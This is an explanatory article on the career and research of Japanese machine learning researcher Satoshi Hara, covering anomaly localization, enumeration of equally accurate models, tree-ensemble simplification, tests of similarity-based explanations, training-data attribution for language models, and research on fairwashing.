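# Satoshi Hara: career and research on interpretable machine learning and its limits

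## Who is Satoshi Hara, and how did his career develop?

Satoshi Hara (原聡) is a Japanese machine learning researcher and a professor at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. He works on explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make the decisions of machine learning models understandable to people. Much of his work tests the methods and explanations this field produces. In *Explainable AI and Its Reliability*, Hara (2025) reviewed the main ways of explaining a model and recent research suggesting that the explanations may not always be reliable. Reliability matters because people who are given a reason for a computer's decision, such as loan applicants or patients, can seldom check it against the model.

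### A refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans, and the model turns down an applicant. If the model is a short list of rules, such as "refuse anyone who missed two payments in the last year", she can read the rule that applies to her and dispute the facts. A model is called interpretable if it is simple enough for people to read directly. Small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, are another example.

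The bank may prefer a black-box model, which is one where people cannot follow how the input leads to the prediction. A model can be a black box because it is complex, like one that combines the votes of several hundred large decision trees, or because the bank keeps it secret, even if it is a simple rule list.

The bank can still give the applicant a reason by running a second procedure after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. It might read "your short time in your current job counted most against you", or it might consist of three past applications that the model treats as similar to hers. This explanation is separate from the model, so it can misdescribe the model, either by accident or because the bank intends it, and the applicant sees only the explanation.

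### Education and posts

Hara studied at two universities in Tokyo before moving to Osaka, though bibliographic sites tend to mention only his Osaka doctorate. According to his entry on the University of Electro-Communications' research portal, *ﾊﾗ ｻﾄｼ* (his name in Japanese script), he studied applied physics at Waseda University from April 2004 to March 2008, then spent two years in the computer science department of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. In April 2010 he moved to Osaka University's Graduate School of Engineering, where he took his doctorate in engineering in 2013.

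From April 2013 to March 2016 he was a researcher at IBM Research Tokyo. He then joined the National Institute of Informatics as a project assistant professor and worked until August 2017 in the Kawarabayashi Large Graph Project, funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) under its ERATO programme. In September 2017 he returned to Osaka as an assistant professor at the Institute of Scientific and Industrial Research (SANKEN), and became an associate professor in April 2020. He left in April 2024 and took up his current chair in May 2024. The University of Electro-Communications' *Hara Satoshi* profile lists no later move.

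### Which variables changed?

Hara's doctoral research compared sets of measurements of one system, taken at different times or under different conditions, to find what had stayed the same. His dissertation, *Study on Learning Invariant Patterns with Second Order Statistics* (2013), uses covariances, which measure how strongly pairs of variables move together. Part of this work concerns stationary subspace analysis, which separates a mixture of signals into parts whose statistics stay constant and parts whose statistics change.

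Hara's work on graphical Gaussian models in the same years leads more directly to his later research. Such a model represents each variable as a point and joins two points if the variables remain related when all the others are held fixed. The precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, records the strength of each link, with zero meaning no link. With limited data, the estimated entries are almost never exactly zero, so every variable seems tied to every other, and two datasets give different matrices even if the system hasn't changed.

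Hara and Washio (2012), in *Learning a Common Substructure of Multiple Graphical Gaussian Models*, dealt with this by splitting the precision matrix of each dataset $i$ into two parts:

$$\Lambda_i = \Theta + \Omega_i$$

Here $\Theta$ holds the links common to all the datasets and $\Omega_i$ holds whatever is peculiar to one of them. The method picks the parts that maximise

$$F(\Theta,\Omega) - \rho\,A(\Theta) - \gamma\,B(\Omega)$$

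The first term, $F$, rewards agreement with the data. It is a weighted sum of the datasets' log-likelihoods, which are higher when the model makes the measurements more probable. The second term penalizes $A$, the sum of the absolute sizes of the common links. This pushes weak links to zero, and Hara and Washio's reason for doing so is that a sparse graph is easier for a person to interpret. The third term uses $B$ to penalize each link that differs between datasets. In the versions that worked best, it treats a link's deviations in all the datasets as one group, which encourages them to become zero together. The constants $\rho$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two penalties. The problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum.

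They tested the method on data from a real car's 42 sensors, recorded in 79 normal states and 20 faulty ones. The fault was a wiring mistake affecting the 24th and 25th sensors. They scored each sensor by how much the relationship between its reading and the other 41 changed after the fault. In some of the four test settings, both mis-wired sensors scored above all the healthy ones in the median run.

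However, one of the existing methods performed nearly as well as the new one. The published figures are also for the best of eleven penalty strengths, chosen separately for each method, and an engineer who did not already know which sensors were faulty could not make that choice. Some healthy sensors also kept high scores, which Hara and Washio attributed to the fault's effects spreading to closely related sensors. Similarly, related inputs are hard to tell apart when people ask which ones drove a model's decision.

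They described the task as identifying the "contributions of each variable to the difference between two datasets". Many post-hoc explanations similarly try to identify each variable's contribution to a model's prediction. The bank's remark about a short time in the current job is one such explanation.

Over the next few years, the answers became more direct and came with guarantees. Hara and Washio (2012) presented *Structure Learning for Anomaly Localization* in a talk that November. Their method penalised differences between two precision matrices by whole rows and columns. Each row corresponds to one variable, so the penalty favours changes concentrated in a few variables over changed links scattered across many.

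At IBM, Hara, Morimura and colleagues (2015) addressed a weakness they saw in a decade of earlier algorithms, which had not been shown to identify the right sensors as anomalous. In *A Consistent Method for Graph Based Anomaly Localization*, they built a graph of the differences between two conditions and searched it for the sparsest subgraph, roughly the set of sensors whose relations with one another had changed least. Sensors outside that set were suspected of being anomalous. Because an exact search is NP-hard, and so computationally intractable in general, they solved a convex approximation and proved it consistent under suitable conditions, meaning that its answer converges on the truth as data accumulate. Consistency gives little indication of how far to trust an answer from a small sample, but it is a stronger claim than a good benchmark score.

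### Faulty quantum states

Hara also applied the idea to physics. A density matrix is a table of numbers describing a quantum state. Physicists reconstruct it from a limited number of measurements, so the entries fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. In *Anomaly detection in reconstructed quantum states using a machine-learning technique* (2014), Hara, Ono and colleagues set out to pick out the few faulty matrices from a batch of mostly good ones.

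The obvious approach is to average the batch and flag whatever lies far from the average. But the faulty matrices are in the average too and pull it towards themselves. Hara and colleagues instead estimated a normal matrix $\theta$ and a deviation $\omega_k$ for each experiment $k$ by minimising

$$\sum_{k}\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat\rho_k-(\theta+\omega_k)\|_F^2+\gamma\sum_k\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}^2\,\omega_{k,ij}^2}$$

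where $\hat\rho_k$ contains the absolute values of the measured entries and the weights $s_{ij}$ balance entries that fluctuate a lot against entries that barely move. This is the sum of a common part and an individual part again, but the penalty now works on one experiment's deviation as a whole. If $\gamma$ is large enough, some of the deviations become exactly zero, and the experiments that keep a non-zero one are the suspects.

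For the laboratory test they produced pairs of entangled photons and reconstructed 300 normal matrices and 50 slightly degraded ones, each from about 1,077 photon pairs. They then drew 1,000 test batches of 25 normal and five degraded matrices. The new method separated normal from degraded matrices more reliably than the averaging method did, both on these batches and on simulated data. They had first tuned $\gamma$ on ten batches in which they knew which matrices were faulty, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the method would work in a laboratory without known faults to tune on. They also used only the absolute values of the matrix entries, ignoring their phases, and left other kinds of error for later. Hara and the same four co-authors published an extension to arbitrary errors in *Physical Review A* in 2016.

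A year later, Hara, Katsuki and colleagues (2017) combined the two lines of work in *Consistent and Efficient Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection*. They proved a consistency result for selecting the features that differ between datasets, this time without assuming bell-shaped distributions. The co-authors included three of the quantum physicists and Hiroki Yanagisawa from the 2015 sensor paper.

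Also in 2017, Hara and Takanori Maehara published a method that lists many equally good choices of input variables for one prediction task, one of several attempts at readable models. The sensor work appears to have led to the work on explanation, judging by the order of these papers, and his grants are consistent with that. In April 2018 he began a project on explaining deep neural networks. Two years later he began *Explanation-guided Machine Learning Model Development*, a project funded by a KAKEN grant of 4.16 million yen that ran to March 2024. Alongside it, he had a project on letting users understand and correct models, in JST's PRESTO programme for individual researchers. His current grant, which runs to March 2028, is about evaluating models actively, which means choosing which few examples to label to learn how good a model is.

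### Chemistry, materials and measurement

Hara kept working with experimental scientists. He and a group of chemists, including Masaru Kondo and Hiroaki Sasai, used machine learning to predict good conditions for a flow reaction (2020) and to screen several conditions at once for an electrochemical oxidation (2021). He also worked with Takashi Kojima, Washio and Masataka Koishi to combine computer simulation and machine learning in a search for better types of filled (reinforced) rubber. Later papers deal with defects in iron and the composition of nucleic acid mixtures.

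He still counts this among his main interests. The University of Electro-Communications' flyer for a lunchtime talk to colleagues, *機械学習・AIをもっと手軽に便利に* (2025; roughly, "making machine learning and AI easier and handier to use"), lists "measurement informatics" alongside explainable AI. Measurement informatics aims to build physical knowledge into the analysis of measurements, much as the quantum project required.

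### Collaborators and awards

Takashi Washio of SANKEN has written papers with Hara over the longest period, from Hara's doctoral years to his recent chemistry research. Most of the other co-authors worked with him on particular problems. In the table, fairwashing means making an unfair model appear fair with a misleading explanation. Data cleansing means finding and removing training examples that make a model worse, and average sensitivity is how much a learning algorithm's output changes, on average, when one randomly chosen training example is deleted. The years are those of joint papers, mostly as listed in two online bibliographies, ML Anthology's *Hara, Satoshi* and dblp's *Satoshi Hara 0001*.

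| Person | Years | Shared subject |
|---|---|---|
| Takashi Washio | 2010–2025 | Shared structure, anomaly detection, materials and chemistry |
| Takanori Maehara | 2017–2020 | Listing alternative models, data cleansing, faked fairness |
| Kazuto Fukuchi | 2019–2020 | Faking fairness by publishing a biased sample of decisions |
| Ulrich Aïvodji | 2019–2023 | Fairwashing, manipulated explanations |
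| Sébastien Gambs | 2019–2021 | Fairwashing |
| Hiromi Arai | 2019–2025 | Fairwashing, later methods for fairer predictions |
| Yuichi Yoshida | 2023 | Average sensitivity of decision trees |
| Naoyuki Terashita | 2022–2025 | Data cleansing for generative models, optimisation |

Hara has continued to work with Yoshida since their one paper in the table. The National Institute of Informatics' *Hara Satoshi* page on research grants lists a 2024–2028 project on making algorithms less sensitive, with Yoshida as principal investigator and Hara as a member.

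The University of Electro-Communications portal gives six awards:

- 2016: Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, annual conference award, for detecting anomalous quantum states
- 2019: Workshop on Information-Based Induction Sciences (IBIS), best presentation, for data cleansing
- 2020: Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, annual conference award, for work on faking fairness in explanations
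- 2022: IBIS, best presentation, for stabilising decision tree learning
- 2023: Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, annual conference award, for stabilising hierarchical clustering, which sorts data into nested groups
- 2024: Asian Conference on Machine Learning, best paper, for *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, written with Yudai Yamamoto

### Telling him apart from his namesakes

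Searches for Hara's publications are likely to miss some of his papers and include some by other people with the same name. In May 2025, dblp listed him under two entries, "Satoshi Hara 0001" at Osaka and "Satoshi Hara 0006" at the University of Electro-Communications, with four other people of the same name numbered in between. By December 2025, the co-author index csauthors listed both affiliations under a single *Satoshi Hara*, with at least 38 papers.

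Merged records, which combine the work of different people with the same name, are harder to spot. Rankless' *Satoshi Hara*, a profile built on the open database OpenAlex, lists 51 papers and 280 citations as one person's work. Thirteen of those papers are in surgery and only nine in artificial intelligence, and the recurrent topics include both ear surgery and machine learning. The co-authors include Washio and Maehara, so part of the record is certainly Hara's, but the totals are useless as a measure of his influence. Excluding all the medical work would also be a mistake, because Hara worked with Sayuri Shimizu and Kiyohide Fushimi on predicting which pneumonia patients would die in hospital. They presented that work at a health economics conference in 2019.

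## How did he try to make models readable?

One of Hara's approaches was to give people several readable models to choose from, because the model with the best score can leave out important variables. He also worked on condensing large models into a few rules, and on offering a readable rule alongside a black-box model.

### One variable can hide another

A common way to get a readable model is the Lasso, a regression method that predicts an outcome $y$ from a weighted sum of the inputs $X$ and sets many of the weights to exactly zero. It picks the weights $\beta$ that minimise

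$$L(\beta)=\tfrac12\|X\beta-y\|_2^2+\rho\|\beta\|_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute weights times a constant $\rho$, the same kind of penalty that Hara and Washio used to remove weak links. People then treat the variables with non-zero weights as the ones that matter.

That reading can mislead when two variables carry almost the same information, such as an applicant's income as she reports it and as her employer reports it. Hara and Maehara (2018), in *Convex Hull Approximation of Nearly Optimal Lasso Solutions*, give a small example with two observations, both with an outcome of 1. One variable equals 1 both times, and the other equals 1 and then 1.025. With $\rho=1$, the quantity to minimise is

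$$\tfrac12\left[(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2+(\beta_1+1.025\,\beta_2-1)^2\right]+|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|$$

The Lasso gives $\beta_2$ a weight of about 0.5 and sets $\beta_1$ to zero, for a score of about 0.744. Using $\beta_1$ instead and setting $\beta_2$ to zero scores 0.750, less than 1% worse. Someone who saw only the Lasso's solution would conclude that the first variable was irrelevant, but if the 1.025 had been 0.975, the Lasso would have kept that variable and dropped the other.

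The year before, *Enumerate Lasso Solutions for Feature Selection* (Hara and Maehara, 2017) had presented a way to find the hidden alternatives. The algorithm solves the ordinary Lasso problem, then bans each variable in the solution, one at a time, and solves again. The new solutions go on a waiting list. The algorithm repeatedly takes the best one off the list, outputs it, and bans each of its variables in turn to find more. Banning a variable cannot improve the score, so the models come out in order from best to worst. In the example above, banning the second variable immediately brings up the first.

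They proved that this can recover the true set of variables under weaker conditions than the Lasso needs. But the algorithm doesn't identify which of the listed models uses the true set, so the user needs some other criterion, such as error on new data. The list may also have to be long if many variables are similar.

On real data, the models performed similarly. In one test, they predicted the activity of a gene related to flowering in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, from a dataset with 216,130 genetic variables and only 167 samples. The top 50 models all scored within 0.05% of the best. The 34th used 39 variables, compared with 45 for the best-scoring model, and predicted the test samples slightly better. But there were only 33 test samples and the errors differed by at most 2%, so this is stronger evidence that the models were equally good than that the lower-ranked ones were better.

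They also separated online posts about PC hardware from posts about Mac hardware. The Lasso selected 39 of 11,648 words. Other solutions replaced "bios" with "drive", or "quadra" and "centris" with "040" and "clock", and their test error was at most 4% higher. Medical researchers have since adapted the method for planning jaw reconstructions, in which surgeons must decide how many segments of leg bone to use.

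### From variables to rules

Hara and Ishihata (2018), in *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models*, applied the same idea to rules, banning one condition at a time instead of one variable. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal histories, to predict who would reoffend within two years. One rule list predicted reoffending for any man with a juvenile crime, and otherwise for anyone with more than three prior offences. A rule set predicted it for any man facing a felony charge and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models give different predictions for a man with one juvenile crime, two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge.

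The algorithm found 40 rule lists in all, and the first few were about as accurate on new cases as the top one. It missed many other good lists because it only outputs a list if it is the best for some set of allowed conditions. A later algorithm, which looks for every good list of up to three rules, found tens of thousands in the COMPAS data.

On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, four different rule sets each covered every poisonous mushroom in the training data. This earned them the highest possible score, which measured only the share of poisonous mushrooms covered. The rules could also cover some edible mushrooms, since a condition qualified if more than 90% of the mushrooms that met it were poisonous.

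In a short Japanese summary of the work, Hara and Ishihata argued that the solution to an optimisation problem need not be the best model in practice. Users can't feel safe relying on a model that contradicts their intuition. A list of candidates lets them pick one that fits it better. Their argument is reasonable if the user is an expert whose knowledge isn't in the data, but a user with a mistaken belief can search the list for a model that confirms it. Hara and Ishihata left open how to find a good model among the candidates, and noted that checking all of them would exhaust most users.

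The 2018 paper with Maehara tried to shorten the reading. It starts from the set of all weights whose score is at most a threshold $\nu$ slightly above the best one:

$$B(\nu)=\{\beta : L(\beta)\le\nu\}$$

This set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models in it is also in it. The weighted averages of a few well-chosen corner points (their "convex hull") can therefore approximate the whole set. To find the corners, the algorithm picks random directions and looks for the model in the set that lies furthest in each direction. It then selects a few of these, each time adding the model furthest from the hull of those already chosen.

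On the hardware posts, 500 models found this way used 889 different words, compared with 39 for the first 500 from the earlier method and 63 for a variant that skipped similar solutions. Accuracy on new posts ranged from 77% to 83%, against 81% for the ordinary Lasso solution. The sampled models are more varied, but they score 5% worse than the best model because they lie on the edge of the set. In high dimensions, a good summary may also need exponentially many points, so the method depends on the set having a fairly simple shape.

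### One account among many

A readable model is therefore only one account of the data. The woman whose loan the bank refused may be able to read the exact rule that the bank applied, but another rule list, just as accurate, might have accepted her. She can't conclude from reading the rule that the data required the bank's decision.

Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman made famous in 2001. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. According to *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising such sets, noisy data make them large, and finite data make some ties between models inevitable.

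Research on the subject has grown a great deal since Hara's papers. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, see the choice among equally accurate models mainly as an opportunity, because a developer can pick a fairer or simpler one without losing accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines a drawback, which is that a prediction about a defendant can change with an arbitrary choice between such models or with retraining on a different sample.

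Listing the whole set is still intractable in general, but researchers have made progress on small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which cites Hara and Ishihata, presents an "anytime" method, which gives usable results even if stopped early. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, recover almost the whole set in most cases, with orders of magnitude less time and memory.

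*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) also argues that the effect makes readable models easier to find. If there are very many good complex models, they probably fill a sizeable region in the space of possible models. Simple models are scattered through that space, so some of them should fall inside the region and be accurate too. This argument depends on the region being large, and it doesn't provide a way to find the simple models. In an example from *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a single readable tree explained 28% of the variation in household income, while an ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%. Another small model might close that gap, but a bank that already has the ensemble is unlikely to give it up before such a model is found.

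### Condensing a forest into a few rules

Hara and Hayashi (2016) started from a tree ensemble in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*. Their paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2018. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and makes one prediction for each box. An ensemble averages the predictions of many trees, whose overlapping boxes divide the inputs into a huge number of tiny regions. In one example with two variables, the true pattern consisted of four squares, but three trees produced 1,297 regions.

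The method looks for the smallest number of regions that still does the job:

1. Collect every yes-or-no question that the trees ask, such as "is the building at least 5.25 high?", and record each training example as a string of answers.
2. Describe a region by the answers it requires. For each question this can be yes, no or either.
3. Fit up to ten regions to the training data, each with its own prediction, while subtracting a penalty for complexity.

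The penalty comes from Bayesian model selection, which favours the simplest model that accounts for the data. For $K$ regions it is

$$\frac{\tau+S+1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(N_k+1)$$

where $S$ is the number of questions, $\tau$ is the number of parameters in each region's prediction, and $N_k$ is the expected number of training examples belonging to region $k$. During fitting, a region with few examples keeps losing them until it disappears, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of rules. This was also about 5 to 20 times faster than trying every number from one to ten.

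In a dataset of simulated buildings, where the task was to predict heating load, the method found four rules based on height and wall area:

| | Small wall area | Large wall area |
|---|---|---|
| Low building | 12.33 | 14.39 |
| Tall building | 28.17 | 37.38 |

Three rival ways of simplifying an ensemble needed 10, 23 and 66 rules for the same task.

Hara and Hayashi's method usually needed three to ten rules, while two of the competing methods needed around 30 to 100 and the third sometimes needed more than 100. Methods with fewer rules were generally less accurate. Two of the methods with long rule lists tended to have the lowest errors, and a plain tree with four rules had the highest on most datasets. Hara and Hayashi's method fell in between and was usually more accurate than the plain tree, using only a few more rules.

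The rules can overlap, however. In a particle physics dataset, the average test case fell under 2.5 of them, and a reader has no obvious way to decide which to believe if they conflict. A more basic problem is that Hara and Hayashi took small errors in predicting the true outcomes as a sign that the rules explained the ensemble adequately. The work on listing models showed that two equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so a low error rate doesn't establish that the rules describe what the ensemble does.

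### A rule beside the black box

In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), Pan, Wang and Hara avoided this problem by making the rule an alternative to the black box instead of a description of it. When a rule covers a case, the user can accept the rule's prediction or use the black box's instead. If the user accepts the rule's prediction, the rule is the actual reason for the decision.

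The rules form a list with the most accurate ones first. In an example about customer credit, the first rule covers 40% of the cases, and using it lowers accuracy by 0.2% compared with using the black box for everyone. The first two rules together cover 70% and lower accuracy by 0.3%. Covering every customer with rules lowers it by 2.8%, so most of the loss comes from the last 30%.

Pan and colleagues call the share of cases decided by rules the transparency, and plot accuracy against it. They can't know in advance how much transparency a user will want, so they train the list to maximise the area under the whole curve:

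$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}(T_m-T_{m-1})\,\frac{A_{m-1}+A_m}{2}$$

Here $T_m$ is the transparency from using the first $m$ rules, and $A_m$ is the overall accuracy when the black box handles the rest. In the credit example, the area is 0.58 percentage points below the black box's accuracy. The training procedure randomly adds, removes, swaps or replaces rules in the list, and mostly keeps the changes that increase the area. A small penalty on each rule keeps the list short.

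With a random forest as the black box, the companion lists had a larger area than two existing kinds of rule list on seven of eight datasets. They beat the better of the two by only 0.004 to 0.011 on a scale that runs to 1. The existing lists had been trained without reference to the black box, so taking it into account during training helped slightly.

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people to choose between a rule and a black box after showing them the estimated accuracy of both. About 80% accepted a relative accuracy loss of up to 4% for a readable rule. At 5%, roughly another fifth switched to the black box, though at least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%. Most participants were computer science and business students answering hypothetical questions, so the exact thresholds may not apply to doctors or loan officers. The range of preferences supports the paper's argument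 for letting users choose.

In a bank, though, the user is the loan officer, not the applicant. The curve assumes the officer settles on the first few rules and applies them to everyone they cover. An officer who chooses case by case could consult both the rule and the black box and use whichever gives the answer they prefer. An applicant whose case goes to the black box gets no reason unless the bank adds a post-hoc explanation.

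## How far did he find that explanations can be trusted?

A bank could explain why it refused an application by showing the applicant a few similar past ones. Hara and his co-authors found that several popular ways of picking such examples work badly and that one simple way works much better. In separate work, he found that people have little reason to trust an explanation from someone who benefits from misleading them.

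A similarity-based explanation justifies a prediction by showing similar training examples. A 2021 press release from Tohoku and Osaka universities illustrates this with a program that labels a photograph "lapwing". Someone who has never heard of the bird can't judge the label, but can compare the photograph with another picture of a lapwing. An earlier study found that people had more confidence in predictions explained this way than in those explained by a list of contributing features. That extra confidence is justified only if the examples are related to how the model works.

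### Three minimum requirements

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures of similarity. Hara was one of the four authors. Each measure $R$ gives a score to every pair of a test case and a training example, and the explanation is the training example with the highest score:

$$\bar z=\arg\max_{z'\in D}R(z_{\text{test}},z')$$

There is no standard way to check directly that an explanation is correct and convincing. They therefore set three requirements that any acceptable measure should meet:

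1. Model randomization test: rank the training examples by similarity using the trained model, then again using a copy with random parameters. The two rankings should be almost unrelated. If they match, the measure is ignoring the model. Other researchers had devised this test in 2018 for a different kind of explanation.
2. Identical class test: the top-ranked example should belong to the class that the model predicted. "This is a cat because it looks like this dog" fails.
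3. Identical subclass test: if the classes contain finer categories, the top-ranked example should share the test case's category. "This cat is an animal because it looks like this frog" fails.

For the subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged each dataset's classes into two large ones, A and B, and trained the model to tell only A from B. They counted only cases the model had classified correctly. A measure succeeded if its top example came from the same original class as the test case. They set this standard because they wanted explanations that would be plausible to any user, and only some people would accept a frog as a reason to call a cat an animal.

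They used six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10), questions (TREC), news headlines (AGNews) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). The models were logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the inputs into probabilities, and neural networks with up to 2.2 million parameters. They ran each test ten times, with 500 test cases each time.

Nine of the measures compare either the raw inputs or the network's internal representations of them, taken from its hidden layers. The other five use the loss gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly increase the model's error on one example. If two examples have gradients pointing the same way, training on one should also reduce the error on the other. The table gives average success rates for six of the 14 measures.

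| Measure | Depends on the model? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Not reliably | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Inner product of loss gradients | Yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of raw inputs | No | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |

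The influence function is a well-known measure that estimates how much the error on a test case would rise if a training example were missing. For a headline about John Kerry widening his lead in a California poll, it picked a sports story about the death of a Greek judoka. The gradient cosine picked a story about a poll of Bush and Kerry. So did the cosine of the raw inputs, which doesn't use the model. The randomization test is needed because an example can look convincing merely by sharing words with the test case.

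### Why large gradients mislead

The inner product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them:

$$\langle g,g'\rangle=\|g\|\,\|g'\|\cos(g,g')$$

Suppose the test case has the gradient (1, 0), a training example of the same class has (0.9, 0.1), and an example of another class has (5, 5). The inner products with the test gradient are

$$1\times0.9+0\times0.1=0.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times5+0\times5=5$$

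so the wrong example wins easily. Dividing by the lengths gives the cosines:

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}}\approx0.99\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2+5^2}}\approx0.71$$

Now the right example wins.

The same thing happened in the experiments, where the inner product and the influence function repeatedly selected the few training examples with very large gradients, whatever the class of the test case. Using cosines also improved other measures. For example, it raised the Fisher kernel's class-test score from 20% to 93% on CIFAR10 with a small network. In his final report to JST, Hara concluded that the improved measures were about as good as the gradient cosine, and recommended the gradient cosine because it is simpler.

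For logistic regression, the gradient cosine splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the input and $r$ is the residual, the predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest). If the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the label is the first class, the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Its inner product with the residual of another example of that class, say (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3), is 0.17. With the residual of an example of the second class, say (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), it is −0.11. The inner product is never negative when two examples have the same label, so the gradient cosine tends to rank examples of the same class higher.

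The class test is easier for gradient measures because they use the labels and the other measures don't. A procedure that returned a random training example with the predicted label would score 100%. The subclass test is harder, and the residual factor alone did no better than chance on it.

The gradient cosine's subclass scores varied widely. With neural networks, it scored 97% on handwritten digits but only 43% on CIFAR10 with the small network. With a larger network on CIFAR10, it scored 54%, while the cosine of all hidden layers scored 71%. Hanawa and colleagues also tried stricter versions of the class and subclass tests, in which all of the top ten examples had to match. The gradient cosine still passed the stricter class test in at least 84% of cases on every dataset, but it passed the stricter subclass test in only 1% to 6% of cases on CIFAR10. The models may be part of the cause,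 since their internal representations of the CIFAR10 categories had no clear boundaries. Still, a bank that shows an applicant several past cases should expect some to be poor matches.

### What passing does not prove

Failing one of these tests is a good reason to reject a measure, but passing them all is not enough to show that it can be trusted. Hanawa and colleagues note that their tests cover only some aspects of whether an explanation is faithful to the model and plausible to the user. Passing the randomization test shows that a measure depends on the model in some way, but not that it reflects how the model reaches its predictions. None of the tests involves removing the chosen example and retraining the model to see whether the prediction changes.

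A measure can also pass the class and subclass tests and still be useless for another purpose. In *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), a measure based on gradient similarity scored about 0.98 on both tests with handwritten digits. But it scored 0.03 at finding training examples with deliberately wrong labels, where random guessing would score 0.5. The influence function scored 0.11 on the class test and 0.99 at finding wrong labels. It favours examples on which the model makes large errors, which helps it find bad data but makes it worse at choosing a typical example.

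Ignoring gradient length may therefore hide training examples that strongly affected the model. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) examines training examples with unusually high error and finds that existing example-based methods handle them badly. But suppressing these outliers can make the explanations less correct, because an odd example may have had a large effect on the model even if it makes a confusing explanation.

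Another objection applies to similarity-based explanation in general. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that someone who can't understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. The refused applicant may see nothing in common between her application and the three that the bank shows her, and a cosine of 0.99 between two long lists of numbers won't help her understand why the applications count as similar.

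### Tracing language models to their training data

Hara's main reservation about the gradient cosine was how much computing power and memory it needed. A gradient has one entry for every parameter, so a model with eight billion parameters has eight billion numbers for each training example. He wrote in the JST report that anyone with enough computing power could already use the method, but that very large networks would need enormous amounts of GPU memory. He thought approximations could probably solve this within a few years.

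Researchers have since made a lot of progress. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed each gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers, but the index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compressed gradients further and worked with a 70-billion-parameter model, though with only 3.8 million examples from a later stage of training. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, trained a small model to imitate gradient-cosine rankings, which made scoring 35 times faster. Storing a full gradient for every document is still infeasible for large language models, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026).

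Chang and colleagues also found that the cosine's advantage over the inner product holds at this scale. For each fact, they trained the model for one extra step on passages picked by one measure or the other, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average increase was 1.95% for the cosine and 0.04% for the inner product, which often picked long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

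The meaning of a high cosine is less clear in a language model. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the same questions in different answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. Gradients from questions on different subjects had a cosine of about 0.4, after correction for noise, if the answer format was similar. Gradients from the same questions in different kinds of format had a cosine of about zero. Hanawa and colleagues' tests could not have revealed this, because every answer in a classification dataset has the same format.

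In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and found little agreement between those that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words. Some of the disagreement is about which passages a method should find. Chang and colleagues found that a keyword search was better than their gradient method at finding passages that state a fact, but that training on the passages from the gradient method affected the model's answers more.

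In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) avoid gradients. Their system takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for exact matches with a model's answer. They warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

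### Explanations from an interested party

Fairwashing is the deliberate use of an explanation to hide a model's unfairness, whereas the problems discussed so far were accidental errors in honest explanations. Someone who receives an innocent-looking reason for a refusal may never learn that she has grounds to contest it. Auditors may also certify an unfair system based on evidence that its owner prepared.

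Aïvodji, Gambs, Arai, Hara and colleagues found in *Fairwashing* (2019) and *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that an unfair model can have an explanation that looks fair and still agrees closely with the model's decisions. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019), Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara reached a similar conclusion about evidence of fairness that decision-makers publish themselves. Hara continued this work with Gabriel Laberge, Yudai Yamamoto and others until 2024. Both groups wrote that they wanted to raise awareness of the risk.

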